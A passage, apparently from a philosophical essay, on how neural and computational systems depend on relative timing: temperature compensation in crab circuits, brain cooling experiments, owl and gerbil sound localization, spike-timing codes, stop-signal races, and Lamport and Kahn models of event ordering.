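Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range*, point out that temperature changes would pose no problem if every process in a system had the same Q10. The whole system would then change speed uniformly and the equations for uniform slowdown would apply, but it is a demanding condition that every process share the same Q10.

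Tang and colleagues built 1,270 computer models of a pacemaker neuron, all of which fired in regular bursts at 23.5°C, and then lowered the temperature to as low as 7°C. They gave the opening and closing rates of every channel the same Q10 of 2. Even so, only 60.5 percent of the models burst at every temperature and sped up steadily with warming. Some switched to single spikes, and some burst more slowly as they got warmer. A likely reason is that the models kept each channel's conductance the same at every temperature. Conductances help determine how fast a neuron's voltage changes, so the voltage and the channels did not slow by the same factor.

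Models of the whole circuit can keep their phases constant with unequal Q10s, but they are hard to find. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) reports that each model requires values for 31 conductances and 24 Q10s, and that a random set has almost no chance of working, so the study used a search procedure. Crabs presumably evolved working sets because a crab whose stomach muscles contracted in the wrong order when warm would have digested poorly.

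The compensation extends to a second rhythm in the same cluster of neurons. The gastric mill rhythm is about ten times slower than the pyloric rhythm, and at 11°C each of its cycles contains a whole number of pyloric cycles. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (Powell, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) found that both rhythms sped up similarly as the temperature rose from 7°C to 23°C, and that they stayed coordinated.

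Growing flies preserve relative timing less well. *Impact of developmental temperature on neural growth, connectivity, and function* (2025) reports that, a quarter of the way through metamorphosis, the fibers of one type of neuron had already reached their target area in the brain in flies kept at 18°C, but not in flies kept at 25°C. Cold slows the growth of these neurons less than it slows the development of the whole fly.

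Biologists also use "temperature compensation" for a clock that keeps the same period at every temperature, and the standard example is the body's daily clock. In *Circadian rhythms remain temperature compensated during a Q neuron–induced hibernation-like state*, Hirano, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found that this clock stays compensated in mice even when their brains cool to about 25°C. The daily clock's absolute speed matters because it has to match the length of the day, which doesn't change with temperature. But the crab's stomach can filter food quickly or slowly as long as the muscles contract in the right order.

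The cold crab circuit comes close to being a functional isomorph of the warm one if the components are neurons, a level of detail Chalmers thinks is probably fine enough for a brain. It is not an isomorph if the components are ion channels, because their rates have changed relative to one another. But even for neurons, his definition also covers how they would respond in states that never occur, and constant phases in an undisturbed rhythm are weak evidence about those responses.

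### Rhythms that break down

Experiments at more extreme temperatures provide some of the missing evidence. In a recording that Marder and colleagues describe, the rhythm was normal at 11°C. At 31°C the PD neurons stopped firing, LP almost stopped, and PY fired continuously without a rhythm. The rhythm came back when the circuit returned to 11°C. Preparations from different crabs responded similarly to moderate temperatures but broke down in different ways at high ones. Marder and colleagues attribute this to individual differences in the amounts of various ion channels. Two circuits can therefore produce the same rhythm and speed up in the same way while having different dependency relations.

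The temperature at which the rhythm breaks down also varies. After the winter of 2011–2012, when the crabs' home waters were 6–8°C warmer than normal, Marder's laboratory found that the rhythm lasted until 36–37°C. One preparation reached 7 cycles per second before it failed. In crabs from the following two years, the rhythm again broke down at lower temperatures.

### Cooling and warming the brains of mammals

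In *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation* (2016), Long, Katlowitz and colleagues cooled parts of the cortex in 16 patients who were awake during brain surgery, while the patients recited the days of the week or a string of numbers. They estimate that tissue 4 millimeters down cooled by 6.6°C on average. Cooling Broca's region, an area of the left frontal lobe, mostly changed the timing of speech. Cooling the nearby speech motor cortex mostly made speech less clear, according to listeners who rated the recordings online.

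Cooling stretched some element of speech at about a quarter of the sites, compressed speech at about 15 percent, and had no significant effect on timing at around 60 percent. Where it changed the length of individual sounds, vowels changed more than consonants. Long and colleagues suggest that Broca's region may contain a sequence generator like the one in HVC. That would explain the stretching but not why some patients talked faster, so it is probably safer to think of cooling as a disturbance that often slows speech than as a speed control.

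Changing the temperature of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, can alter how rats judge time. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) found that the pattern of activity in the striatum ran faster when rats judged an interval to be long and slower when they judged it to be short. To test whether the speed of the pattern causes the judgment, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) cooled and warmed the striatum in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*.

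*The Timekeeper Within* (Champalimaud Foundation, 2023) describes an experiment in which rats heard two tones and reported whether the interval between them was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. They chose "short" more often when the striatum was cooled and "long" more often when it was warmed. In anesthetized rats, cooling stretched the pattern of striatal activity over time and warming compressed it.

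If cooling makes the striatal pattern take 10 percent longer, for example, then after 1.6 seconds it has reached the state that it normally reaches after about 1.45, and the rat may answer "short". The error depends on the tones keeping their normal timing. If the second tone also came 10 percent later, the pattern would be in its usual state when the tone sounded. The rats' movements did not slow down, so the experiment changed the timing of one part of the animal relative to both its other parts and the world. It measured the rats' choices, but not whether the interval felt shorter to them.

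Some recent work casts doubt on whether cooling the cortex slows it. In *Mild Focal Cooling Decouples Dendrites to Reconfigure Cortical Output*, Habibi Matin, Xiao and Jayant (2026) cooled the surface of the mouse cortex area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. The surface temperature fell by about 14°C, but the temperature 0.6 millimeters down fell by less than 4°C. Large neurons in this area have their cell bodies deep in the cortex and some of their branches just under the surface, so different parts of the same neuron were at different temperatures. The mice still moved their whiskers at the normal frequency, but the movements became smaller, and the mice got worse at telling which of two neighboring whiskers had been touched.

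In brain slices, the researchers cooled only the neurons' upper branches, from 35°C to 29°C. These neurons fire a burst of spikes when an input to the upper branches and a spike from the cell body arrive close enough together. Cooling widened the time window for triggering a burst from 13.5 to 27.5 milliseconds. In a separate test that imitated conditions in a living brain, bursts became rarer, but the average interval between spikes did not change significantly. Uniform slowing would have lengthened the window and the intervals by the same factor. Here the window doubled while the intervals stayed about the same, so some pairs of signals that had been too far apart to trigger a burst could now trigger one.

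Chilling Ann would probably not turn her into her slowed twin. Her neurons would slow by different proportions, and her brain, unlike the crab's nervous system, did not evolve to work at 10°C. A computer simulation is a better candidate for the twin, because it can keep the simulated neurons at one temperature while the computer running them is slowed.

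## Sound localization in the barn owl and codes that use spike times

The crab's stomach circuit can work at several speeds because its timing doesn't have to match anything outside it. The circuit that a barn owl uses to find a mouse in the dark can't vary its speed as freely. When a mouse rustles to the owl's right, the sound reaches the right ear a fraction of a millisecond before the left, and the owl uses this interval to tell how far to the right the mouse is. It judges the mouse's height from the difference in loudness between its ears. The interval depends on the width of the owl's head and the speed of sound, so it stays the same when neurons slow down.

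The intervals are just as short in other animals. Brand (2003), in *Precise Temporal Processing in the Gerbil Auditory Brainstem*, gives the largest possible difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears as about 650 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a person, 400 for a cat and 120 for a gerbil. People can detect differences of 7 to 30 microseconds between the ears, even though they don't notice a silent gap in a noise shorter than one or two milliseconds.

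### Delay lines and coincidence detectors

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure such short intervals. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Neurons carrying signals from each ear fire at a fixed point in the cycle of the sound wave, so their spikes preserve its timing.
2. Other neurons, the coincidence detectors, fire most when spikes from the two ears arrive together.
3. The signals travel along delay lines, nerve fibers that take different lengths of time to reach different detectors.

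Suppose the signal from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer to reach a detector than the signal from the left ear does. The detector fires most when the sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, because the two signals then arrive at the detector together. A row of detectors with different delays forms a map of directions, and the most active detector indicates where the sound came from.

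Brand reports that birds meet all three assumptions. In the owl, fibers from one side of the brain enter an area called the nucleus laminaris from above, and fibers from the other side enter it from below. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi showed in 1988 and 1990 that these fibers act as delay lines, and that the neurons they reach fire according to the relative timing of the two ears' signals. Other recordings showed that the time difference the neurons respond to best changes steadily with depth. Neurons in the owl's hearing system can also fire in step with tones of up to 8,000 cycles per second, at which each cycle lasts 125 microseconds.

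### A mouse thirty degrees to the right

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from an owl. Let the difference between the ears be 200 microseconds for a sound directly to one side, and for a sound at an angle θ from straight ahead let it be

difference = 200 µs × sin θ

A mouse 30 degrees to the right then produces a difference of 100 microseconds. Suppose, for simplicity, that the left ear's signal takes 2,000 microseconds to reach every detector, while the right ear's takes between 1,800 and 2,200, depending on the detector. If the sound reaches the right ear at time zero, it reaches the left ear at 100 microseconds, and the left ear's signal reaches all the detectors at 2,100. Only the detector that the right ear's signal takes 2,100 microseconds to reach receives both signals at once, so it is the detector for 30 degrees.

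If the right-hand line slows by 3 percent, about as much as one degree of cooling slowed the zebra finch's song, the right ear's signal reaches the 30-degree detector at 2,163 microseconds, 63 microseconds too late. The signals now coincide at a detector whose right-hand delay was originally about 2,039 microseconds, since 2,039 × 1.03 ≈ 2,100. That detector represents a difference of 39 microseconds, or a direction of 11 degrees. If the mouse is three meters away, the owl lands almost a meter to the left of the mouse.

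Slowing both lines by 3 percent does much less harm. The left ear's signal arrives at 2,160 microseconds and coincides with the right ear's at the detector tuned to 97 microseconds, so the owl aims at 29 degrees. The error is small because the circuit measures the gap between two delays, and that gap has grown by only 3 percent.

A larger slowdown of both lines does matter. If they become ten times slower while the sound and the head stay the same, the signals coincide at the detector for a 10-microsecond difference, and the mouse seems to be only 3 degrees off center. In general, a circuit slowed by a factor of k treats a time difference of d as if it were d/k. With k = 10, every sound from far left to far right seems to come from within about 6 degrees of straight ahead. Neurons that kept in step with tones of 8,000 cycles per second could also do so only up to 800, so the owl might be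 unable to locate the rustling at all.

If the sound slows down tenfold as well, it reaches the left ear 1,000 microseconds after the right. The signals from both ears then arrive at the 30-degree detector at 21,000 microseconds. The sound's pitch has also dropped tenfold, so the neurons can follow it, and the time window in which a detector combines two spikes has grown tenfold. The owl turns toward the mouse at a tenth of its normal speed.

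So the circuit's delays matter only relative to the time sound takes to cross the head. An owl whose brain ran ten times slower and whose head was ten times as wide could locate a mouse correctly, provided the mouse's noise was low enough in pitch. Slowing only the owl's brain would leave its internal rules intact but give it input with the wrong timing, as with the outside clicks in the circuit of three neurons.

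### A different method in gerbils

Mammals have coincidence detectors too, in an area called the medial superior olive. If gerbils used Jeffress's map, different neurons there would fire most at different time differences, spread across the range that gerbils naturally hear, up to 120 microseconds in either direction. Brand recorded from these neurons and found that most fired most at differences on the edge of this range or outside it. Physics Today's *Inhibition in the Brain Plays a Key Role in Sound Localization* (2002) describes one that fired most when the sound reached the ear on the opposite side of the head from the neuron 200 microseconds before the other ear. The researchers could use headphones to produce this difference, which is longer than any a gerbil hears from natural sounds.

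Within the natural range, such a neuron fires faster as the sound moves further toward the opposite side. All the neurons in Brand's sample responded more strongly to sounds on the opposite side, so a sound moving to the right raises the firing rate on the left side of the brain and lowers it on the right. The gerbil's brain could work out the sound's direction from these rates, without a separate detector for each direction.

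The neurons need precisely timed inhibition to do this. Blocking inhibition with strychnine shifted that neuron's preferred difference toward zero, and four others behaved similarly. A neuron that prefers a difference of zero is of little use for telling left from right, because it fires at about the same rate whether the sound arrives 60 microseconds early at one ear or at the other. Brand proposes that, in every cycle of the sound, inhibition from the far ear arrives just before excitation from that ear. In a later thesis, Pecka reports that steadily applying the inhibitory chemical spoiled the tuning in much the same way as blocking it, which suggests that the timing of the inhibition matters and not just its amount.

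The gerbil's firing rates therefore depend on timing at an earlier stage. If an experimenter slowed only the inhibitory pathway, the neurons could fire at the wrong rates, and the sound would seem to come from the wrong direction.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other mammals. *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding* (Brand, Grothe and colleagues, 2002) says that compelling evidence for a Jeffress map in mammals is lacking. But the hearing researcher Shigeyuki Kuwada told Physics Today that in most other mammals, particularly those with larger heads, the preferred differences do lie within the natural range. Brand answers that even if cats used the gerbil's method, their range is so wide that a neuron could prefer a difference of 400 microseconds and still fall within it. This is a fair reply, but it means that a cat's preferred differences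 cannot show which method it uses.

Brand also doubts an earlier study that found a weak map in cats. The electrodes in that study always passed from neurons tuned to high pitches to neurons tuned to low ones. If the preferred difference varies with pitch in cats, as it does in gerbils, that variation could look like a map of directions.

### Counts, order and coincidence

The owl's detectors and the gerbil's later stages use different features of the spikes they receive. Neuroscientists call each way of using spikes a neural code. A rate code depends on how many spikes a neuron fires in some interval. A coincidence code depends on whether spikes from different neurons arrive within a short time of each other. A third kind depends only on the order in which neurons fire.

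Simon Thorpe, Rufin VanRullen and others proposed codes based on the first spikes partly because vision is fast. *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences* notes that people can recognize objects within about 150 milliseconds. If the signals pass through several brain areas in turn, each area has only tens of milliseconds to process them. A neuron firing 20 spikes per second produces on average less than half a spike in 20 milliseconds, so counting its spikes reveals little. The brain could instead count spikes across many neurons, but neurons tend to fluctuate together, and averaging does not remove shared fluctuations.

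Bonilla, Gautrais and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing time-to-first-spike coding schemes*, describe a mechanism for reading the order. Each spike that reaches the receiving neuron makes it less sensitive to the next, so it responds most strongly when its strongest connections deliver their spikes first. Suppose that inputs A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and that each arrival halves the neuron's sensitivity. The response to the order A, B, C is

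3 + 2/2 + 1/4 = 4.25

and the response to C, B, A is

1 + 2/2 + 3/4 = 2.75

If the neuron needs a total of 4 to fire, it fires for the first order but not for the second. Spikes from A, B and C at 10, 12 and 20 milliseconds have the same effect as spikes at 10, 18 and 19. Delaying A by 1 millisecond in the first set changes nothing, but delaying it by 3 changes the order to B, A, C and lowers the total to 3.75, so the neuron doesn't fire.

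Cariani and Baker (2022), in *Time Is of the Essence*, distinguish codes that use the order of spikes from codes that use the actual delay before each spike. Stretching or compressing time equally for all the inputs changes the delays but preserves the order. The receiving neuron may still need a signal that marks when a new sequence begins. It also has to retain the effect of the first spike until the last one arrives, which becomes harder if the spikes spread out and it does not slow down with them.

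The table assumes that "receivers" are the neurons that respond to the spikes.

| Code | Everything slows down together | Only the receivers keep their old speed | One input arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Works as before | Fewer spikes in each interval | Little effect unless spikes fall outside the interval |
| Order of first spikes | Works as before | Works if the receivers retain the early spikes for long enough | No effect until one spike overtakes another |
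| Coincidence | Works as before | Fails unless the spikes arrive almost exactly together | Fails once the spikes no longer fit in the window |

Something like a shared time change may occur naturally in the cortex. In *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, Isbister, Reyes-Puerta and colleagues (2021) repeatedly moved a single whisker of an anesthetized rat and compared the first spikes of pairs of neurons. On some trials, both neurons fired early or both fired late. One often shifted more than the other, so the interval between their spikes stretched or shrank from trial to trial.

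Isbister and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in how excitable both neurons were, and suggest that the receiving neurons might change along with them. If so, a pattern could carry the same information at different speeds. They did not test whether the receiving neurons change in this way, but their results suggest that researchers who look only for fixed intervals will miss some precise patterns.

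### Learning from the interval between spikes

The interval between spikes in two connected neurons can also affect how strongly one later influences the other. For *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, Bi and Poo (1998) grew rat neurons in a dish and recorded from connected pairs. They made the sending neuron fire 60 times, once per second, and controlled when the receiving neuron fired.

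If the receiving neuron fired within 20 milliseconds after the signal reached it, the connection strengthened by an average of 48 percent in 14 connections. If it fired within 20 milliseconds before the signal, the connection weakened by an average of 18 percent in 12 connections. Only about 5 milliseconds separated the two windows. This effect, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, does not occur at every connection. Connections that were already strong did not strengthen much, and those onto inhibitory neurons did not change.

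Suppose a receiving neuron fires 5 milliseconds after a signal arrives, so the connection strengthens. If everything slows down tenfold, the interval becomes 50 milliseconds and the window grows from 20 milliseconds to 200, so the connection still strengthens. If the spikes slow down but the chemistry of the connection does not, the 50-millisecond interval is outside the 20-millisecond window and the connection stays the same. If only the signal is late, by 11 milliseconds, the receiving neuron fires 6 milliseconds before the signal arrives and the connection weakens.

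A delay can therefore have no effect on what a circuit does today and still change what it does after a week of learning.

### How precise the cortex needs to be

Neuroscientists disagree about how much the cortex relies on precise spike times. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in one neuron of a rat's cortex produces about 28 extra spikes in other neurons. If those spikes have similar effects, one stray spike soon disturbs the timing of much of the activity around it. Spike counts over many neurons would be less affected, and London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code.

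Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, found that the spreading activity is not all noise. They used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 percent of the other neurons they recorded fired more, and fewer than 1 percent fired less. Doubling the number of added spikes increased the response by only about a fifth. A computer program could identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others much more often than chance.

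The effect did not require the added spikes to coincide with others or to come in a rapid burst, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that neither tight synchrony nor repeated firing is strictly necessary for the cortex to transmit such information. This is evidence against the claim that isolated spikes get lost, but not much evidence about millisecond timing, because the microscope took one image every 22 milliseconds and the main analysis counted spikes over 132 milliseconds.

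Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, review experiments on how precisely researchers must measure spike times to recover all the information the spikes carry about what an animal is sensing. In the cortical areas that first receive signals from the senses, the required precision is 2 to 5 milliseconds for touch, 5 to 10 for hearing, 10 to 100 for vision and smell, and more than 100 for taste.

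An animal may not use all the information its spikes carry. In one set of experiments, rats learned to distinguish simultaneous electrical pulses at two nearby points in the cortex from pulses that were slightly out of step. They could detect offsets as short as 1 millisecond in the touch area, 3 in the hearing area and 15 in the visual area. So the rest of the brain can use such small differences, at least when an experimenter produces them and rewards the rat for noticing.

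Evidence about ordinary perception is more mixed. When animals judged textures, millisecond-precise spike times in the touch area predicted correct answers better than spike counts over tens of milliseconds, but another study of touch found the opposite. Panzeri and colleagues think precise timing is an important part of the code, but acknowledge that most of the evidence is observational. Few experiments have changed the timing of spikes and checked whether the animal's perception changes.

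*The neural code of perceptual inference* suggests a middle position, in which spikes have the greatest effect when neurons coordinate them within a millisecond and less effect when the coordination is looser. One level of precision seems unlikely to be right for the whole cortex, because the figures vary so much between the senses.

### The grain of timing in a functional isomorph

Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine a system's behavioral capacities, which for the owl is very fine. With the illustrative numbers, moving a sound from straight ahead to one degree off center changes the difference in arrival time between the ears by 3.5 microseconds, less than a fifth of a percent of the 2,000 microseconds a signal takes to reach the detectors. If the owl can tell these directions apart, a CSA of the circuit needs steps of about 3.5 microseconds when it runs at the owl's speed.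 The gerbil's circuit needs similar precision in its inhibitory pathway, although the circuit's output is a firing rate.

The stimulation experiments in the rat's cortex suggest a grain of at most 1 millisecond in the touch area and 15 milliseconds in the visual area. An isomorph with a coarser grain could not distinguish pulses that the rat can learn to distinguish. Finer differences might matter in other tasks.

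In a circuit that uses only the order of spikes, any delay on one line, however small, reverses the order for some possible inputs. Inputs that never occur count too, as they did in the circuit of three neurons. The useful limit on the grain is the smallest reversal that affects what the animal can do.

A circuit that uses a rate code tolerates the largest shifts in spike timing, since a spike can move by several milliseconds without changing the count. But if its connections change with timing as those in Bi and Poo's experiments did, a shift of 10 milliseconds can weaken a connection that would otherwise have been strengthened. An isomorph of that circuit has to keep the timing precise enough for learning, even though the rate code doesn't need that precision.

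## The race between starting and stopping an action

In a race, the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first, whereas a coincidence detector in the owl's brain responds when two signals arrive together. If a traffic light turns red just as a driver is about to press the accelerator, her foot stays still only if her brain cancels the movement before it starts. Psychologists study this kind of race with the stop-signal task. Races between computer processes can make a program give different results on different runs, and engineers know how to build systems that avoid such races.

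### The stop-signal task

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical version of the task. Green arrows appear on a screen, and the participant presses the left or right key to match each one. On a quarter of the trials, "XX" replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the participant must not press either key.

Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, explained performance in such tasks as a race. The arrow starts a go process, the stop signal starts a stop process, and the two run at once. If the go process finishes first, the participant presses the key. If the stop process finishes first, she doesn't. So

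P(pressing despite the signal) = P(go time < signal delay + stop time)

Suppose a participant's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100. The signal comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, and the stop process always takes 200 milliseconds, so it finishes 450 milliseconds after the arrow, half a standard deviation below the mean go time. About 31 percent of her go times are shorter than this, so she presses the key on about that share of the trials with a signal.

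| Change | Go time, mean and deviation (ms) | Signal delay (ms) | Stop time (ms) | Probability of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500, 100 | 250 | 200 | 0.31 |
| Everything takes ten times as long | 5,000, 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 0.31 |
| Only the go process takes a fifth longer | 600, 120 | 250 | 200 | 0.11 |
| Only the stop process takes a fifth longer | 500, 100 | 250 | 240 | 0.46 |
| The participant takes ten times as long, but the delay stays the same | 5,000, 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 0.003 |

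Making everything ten times slower has no effect because it multiplies both sides of the inequality by ten, but slowing only one process by a fifth has a large effect.

In the last row, the participant has slowed down but the experimenter has not. Relative to her own processing, the signal comes ten times earlier, as if a normal-speed participant had received it after 25 milliseconds, so she almost always stops in time and might seem to have remarkable self-control. If she instead ran ten times faster than normal, she would usually press the key about 50 milliseconds after the arrow, long before the signal.

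Many experimenters would correct for this without meaning to. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend lengthening the delay after each successful stop and shortening it after each failure, often by 50 milliseconds, until the participant stops about half the time. In the example, the delay would settle at around 300 milliseconds for the normal participant and 3,000 for the slowed one. Going from 250 to 3,000 milliseconds would take at least 55 successful stops, but the delay would then match the slowed participant's speed.

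Logan and Cowan's theory also covers stopping triggered by something other than an outside signal, such as an error during performance. If all of a person's processes slowed by the same factor, she would make the error later and take proportionally longer to notice it, so her chance of stopping in time would stay the same.

### Whether the two processes affect each other

When a participant stops successfully, there is no response to time, so researchers have to infer how long the stop process takes. In the example, the participant fails on 31 percent of stop trials, and the fastest 31 percent of her ordinary go times are below 450 milliseconds. Researchers would conclude that the stop process finishes at 450 milliseconds, which is 200 milliseconds after the stop signal.

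This reasoning assumes context independence: the stop signal doesn't affect the go process, so go times have the same distribution whether or not a signal appears. The standard model also assumes stochastic independence, meaning that how long the go process takes on a given trial doesn't help predict how long the stop process takes on that trial.

If both assumptions hold, responses that people fail to stop should be faster on average than ordinary go responses, because only the faster go processes finish before the stop process. In the example, the 31 percent of responses that are not stopped take 386 milliseconds on average, compared with 500 for all go responses. If the stop signal came only 100 milliseconds after the go signal, the few responses not stopped would average about 263 milliseconds.

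In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction on 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 conditions. They compared each failed stop with the go response on the trial just before it, so that gradual changes in a person's speed would not distort the result. When the stop signal came less than 200 milliseconds after the go stimulus, failed stops were on average slower than ordinary responses, which an independent race cannot produce. The effect was statistically significant in only 6 of the 25 conditions taken separately, where short delays were often rare, but it was significant in an analysis of all the conditions together.

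Bissett and colleagues conclude that an early stop signal slows or impairs the go process. The effect seemed to grow the longer a person handled both processes at once, which would make sense if they compete for limited mental resources. It could also affect many published results, since about half of the stop trials had delays of 200 milliseconds or less.

Other studies have not found the problem. Donzallaz, Godmann and colleagues (2026), in *Context Independence Assumption In the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, analyzed 109 conditions from public datasets and found no systematic violations. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* found no violation in four checks, including the one Bissett and colleagues used. It suggests that its simple go task, in which people pressed the key matching an arrow, may explain the difference. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal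 Task* provides some support for this. For the easiest number comparisons, failed stops averaged 483 milliseconds and ordinary responses 545, a significant difference in the predicted direction. For the hardest, the averages were 550 and 571, which did not differ significantly.

Even when failed stops are too slow, the signal may not be affecting the go process. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen if context independence holds but stochastic independence fails. For example, a person might be alert on half the trials, with a go time of 400 milliseconds and a stop time of 150, and drowsy on the other half, with a go time of 600 and a stop time of 550. If the signal comes after 100 milliseconds, she always stops when alert, because the stop process finishes at 250 milliseconds, before the go process,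 and always fails when drowsy, because it finishes at 650, which is too late. Her failed stops take 600 milliseconds and her ordinary responses average 500, although the signal never affects the go process.

This works only if drowsiness slows the stop process by a larger factor than the go process. If it slowed both by the same factor while the signal delay stayed fixed, she would be more likely to fail on her fast trials, and failed stops would again be faster than average.

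The neurons that start and stop a movement belong to one network and affect one another, so it is puzzling how the two processes could be independent. Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, showed that a simple network of competing units can still behave like an independent race if the two processes run separately for most of their course and interact strongly only near the end.

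The independent race therefore seems to be a good approximation for easy tasks with delays above 200 milliseconds, and a less reliable one for hard tasks with short delays. This doesn't matter for a uniform slowdown, because a go time shorter than the delay plus the stop time is still shorter when all three are ten times as long, however the two processes influence each other. But it matters when only one process slows down. The figure of 0.11 in the table assumes that a slower go process doesn't affect the stop process. If the two compete for resources, a slower go process might also slow the stop process, and the participant would fail to stop more often than the table indicates.

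### Races between computer processes

Suppose that a number x in a computer's memory is 1, and that two processes each run one line:

Process A: x = x + 1

Process B: x = x × 2

x ends up as 4 if A runs first and 3 if B runs first. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on timing that the program does not control. Real processors usually read x, do the calculation and write the result in separate steps, so both processes may read 1 before either writes. Then x ends up as 2, as if one of the lines had never run. Threads on graphics chips can race in the same way.

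If A runs at 3 milliseconds and B at 5, slowing the whole computer a thousandfold keeps them in the same order, so the result is still 4. Delaying only A by 3 milliseconds makes it run after B, which changes the result to 3.

The order of events matters here more than the lengths of the intervals between them. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined such an order without referring to physical clocks. His system consists of processes that send one another messages, and sending or receiving a message counts as an event. Event a "happened before" event b if one of these is true:

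1. a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first;
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message;
3. a happened before some other event that happened before b.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither "happened before" the other, even if a wall clock would show one occurring earlier. Concurrent events can't have influenced each other. Lamport draws the same events in two diagrams, with different amounts of time between them, and observes that without physical clocks there is no way to decide which is better.

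Keeping this order is a weaker requirement than keeping relative timing. If one process slows down while the others do not, the ratios between intervals change, but the happened-before relation stays the same as long as every process still sends and receives the same messages in the same order.

Lamport also gives an example in which one message overtakes another. Suppose a central process lets others use a printer in the order in which their requests arrive. P1 sends a request, which takes 10 milliseconds to arrive. P1 immediately sends a message to P2, which takes 2 milliseconds, and P2 responds by sending its own request, which takes 3. P2's request arrives at 5 milliseconds and P1's at 10, so P2 gets the printer first, although P1's request happened before P2's. Slowing everything down by the same factor preserves this mistake, but cutting the delay on P1's request to 4 milliseconds corrects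 it.

Lamport's solution is to number the messages. Each process keeps a counter, which it increases between events, and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number. P2's request therefore always has a higher number than P1's. A process uses the printer only when its request has the lowest number it knows of and it has received a higher number from every other process. A fixed rule settles ties. P2 therefore cannot get the printer before P1, however long the messages take.

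The disadvantage is that all the other processes have to wait if one fails. Lamport notes that the idea of failure makes sense only in physical time. Without physical time, nobody could distinguish a failed process from one pausing between two events.

In the circuit of three neurons, a signal from A that arrives after B's may be in time to make C fire or too late. The two signals arrive in the same order in both cases, but the happened-before relation can still distinguish the cases because the closing of C's window is also an event. A's signal comes before it in the first case and after it in the second. So a coincidence detector contains a race between the later signal and the end of the window.

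### Systems in which delays make no difference

Most digital circuits follow a clock signal, and each part has to finish its work before the next tick. Engineers can instead build delay-insensitive circuits, which work correctly however long their parts and wires take. In these circuits, a part with data to send signals a request and holds the data in place until the receiver signals that it has taken them.

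A common component in such circuits is the Muller C-element, whose output turns on only when both its inputs are on and turns off only when both are off. If neuron C worked this way, and B's signal stayed on until A's arrived, C would fire no matter how late A's signal was.

Alain Martin showed in 1990 that very few circuits made of ordinary logic gates are strictly delay-insensitive, so designers usually assume that certain branches of the same wire have nearly equal delays. Even circuits designed to tolerate delays therefore normally depend a little on relative timing.

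The same approach works in software. *Communicating processes and occam* describes occam, a programming language in which a process that sends a value and the process that receives it must wait for each other. This rule corresponds directly to the signaling conventions of circuits without a clock. If processes don't acknowledge what they receive, the program is often sensitive to timing.

Gilles Kahn proved a general result of this kind in 1974. *Kahn Process Networks* (2000) describes his systems as sets of processes that each carry out one instruction at a time and communicate only through queues. Each queue has one sender and one receiver, and values leave it in the order they entered. A process that tries to read from an empty queue must wait until a value arrives. It can't check whether the queue is empty and do something else.

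Kahn showed that the sequence of values passing through every queue is then the same whatever the relative speeds of the processes, provided that any process able to continue eventually does. A process cannot measure how long it has waited, so the length of the wait cannot affect what it does next. Lee states the requirement mathematically by saying that each process must be a continuous function from input sequences to output sequences. This means that further input can add to the output but never change what the process has already sent, and that the process doesn't need infinitely many inputs before it can produce an output.

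Suppose a process repeatedly takes one number from queue P and one from queue Q and sends out their sum. If P delivers 1, 2, 3 and Q delivers 10, 20, 30, the process sends out 11, 22, 33. If Q becomes a thousand times slower, the same sums come out later. A process that passes on whichever number arrives first may send out 1, 10, 2 or 1, 2, 10, depending on the speeds. This second process breaks Kahn's rules because it has to respond to one queue while the other is empty.

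Following Kahn's rules guarantees that relative speed doesn't affect the outputs, but some systems that break the rules also have this property. For example, a process that adds six whole numbers in the order they arrive, and outputs only the total, gives the same answer for every order.

If the brain of the person watching the clapping film were a Kahn network, one process might combine the next image with the next sound. An engineer who slowed only the route from the eyes would delay the perception of every clap. But the process would wait for the third image and still combine it with the third sound, so the person would have no reason to say that image and sound were out of sync. The owl's brain works differently because its detectors don't wait for a late signal.

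A Kahn network could not perform the stop-signal task by simply checking for a stop signal before pressing the key. On most trials there is no signal, so it would wait forever. A designer could avoid this by having the input queue deliver a value for every 10 milliseconds of the trial, with 1 for "signal" and 0 for "no signal". The network could then count the values and run the race correctly at any speed, because the delay would be part of its input.

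### Delays as states of an automaton

A combinatorial-state automaton can similarly include a race by counting steps. A countdown represents a delay by giving one component more possible states, whereas the relay chains described earlier add more components.

Let each step stand for 10 milliseconds, and take a trial on which the go process needs 480 milliseconds and the stop process 200. The automaton has three main components:

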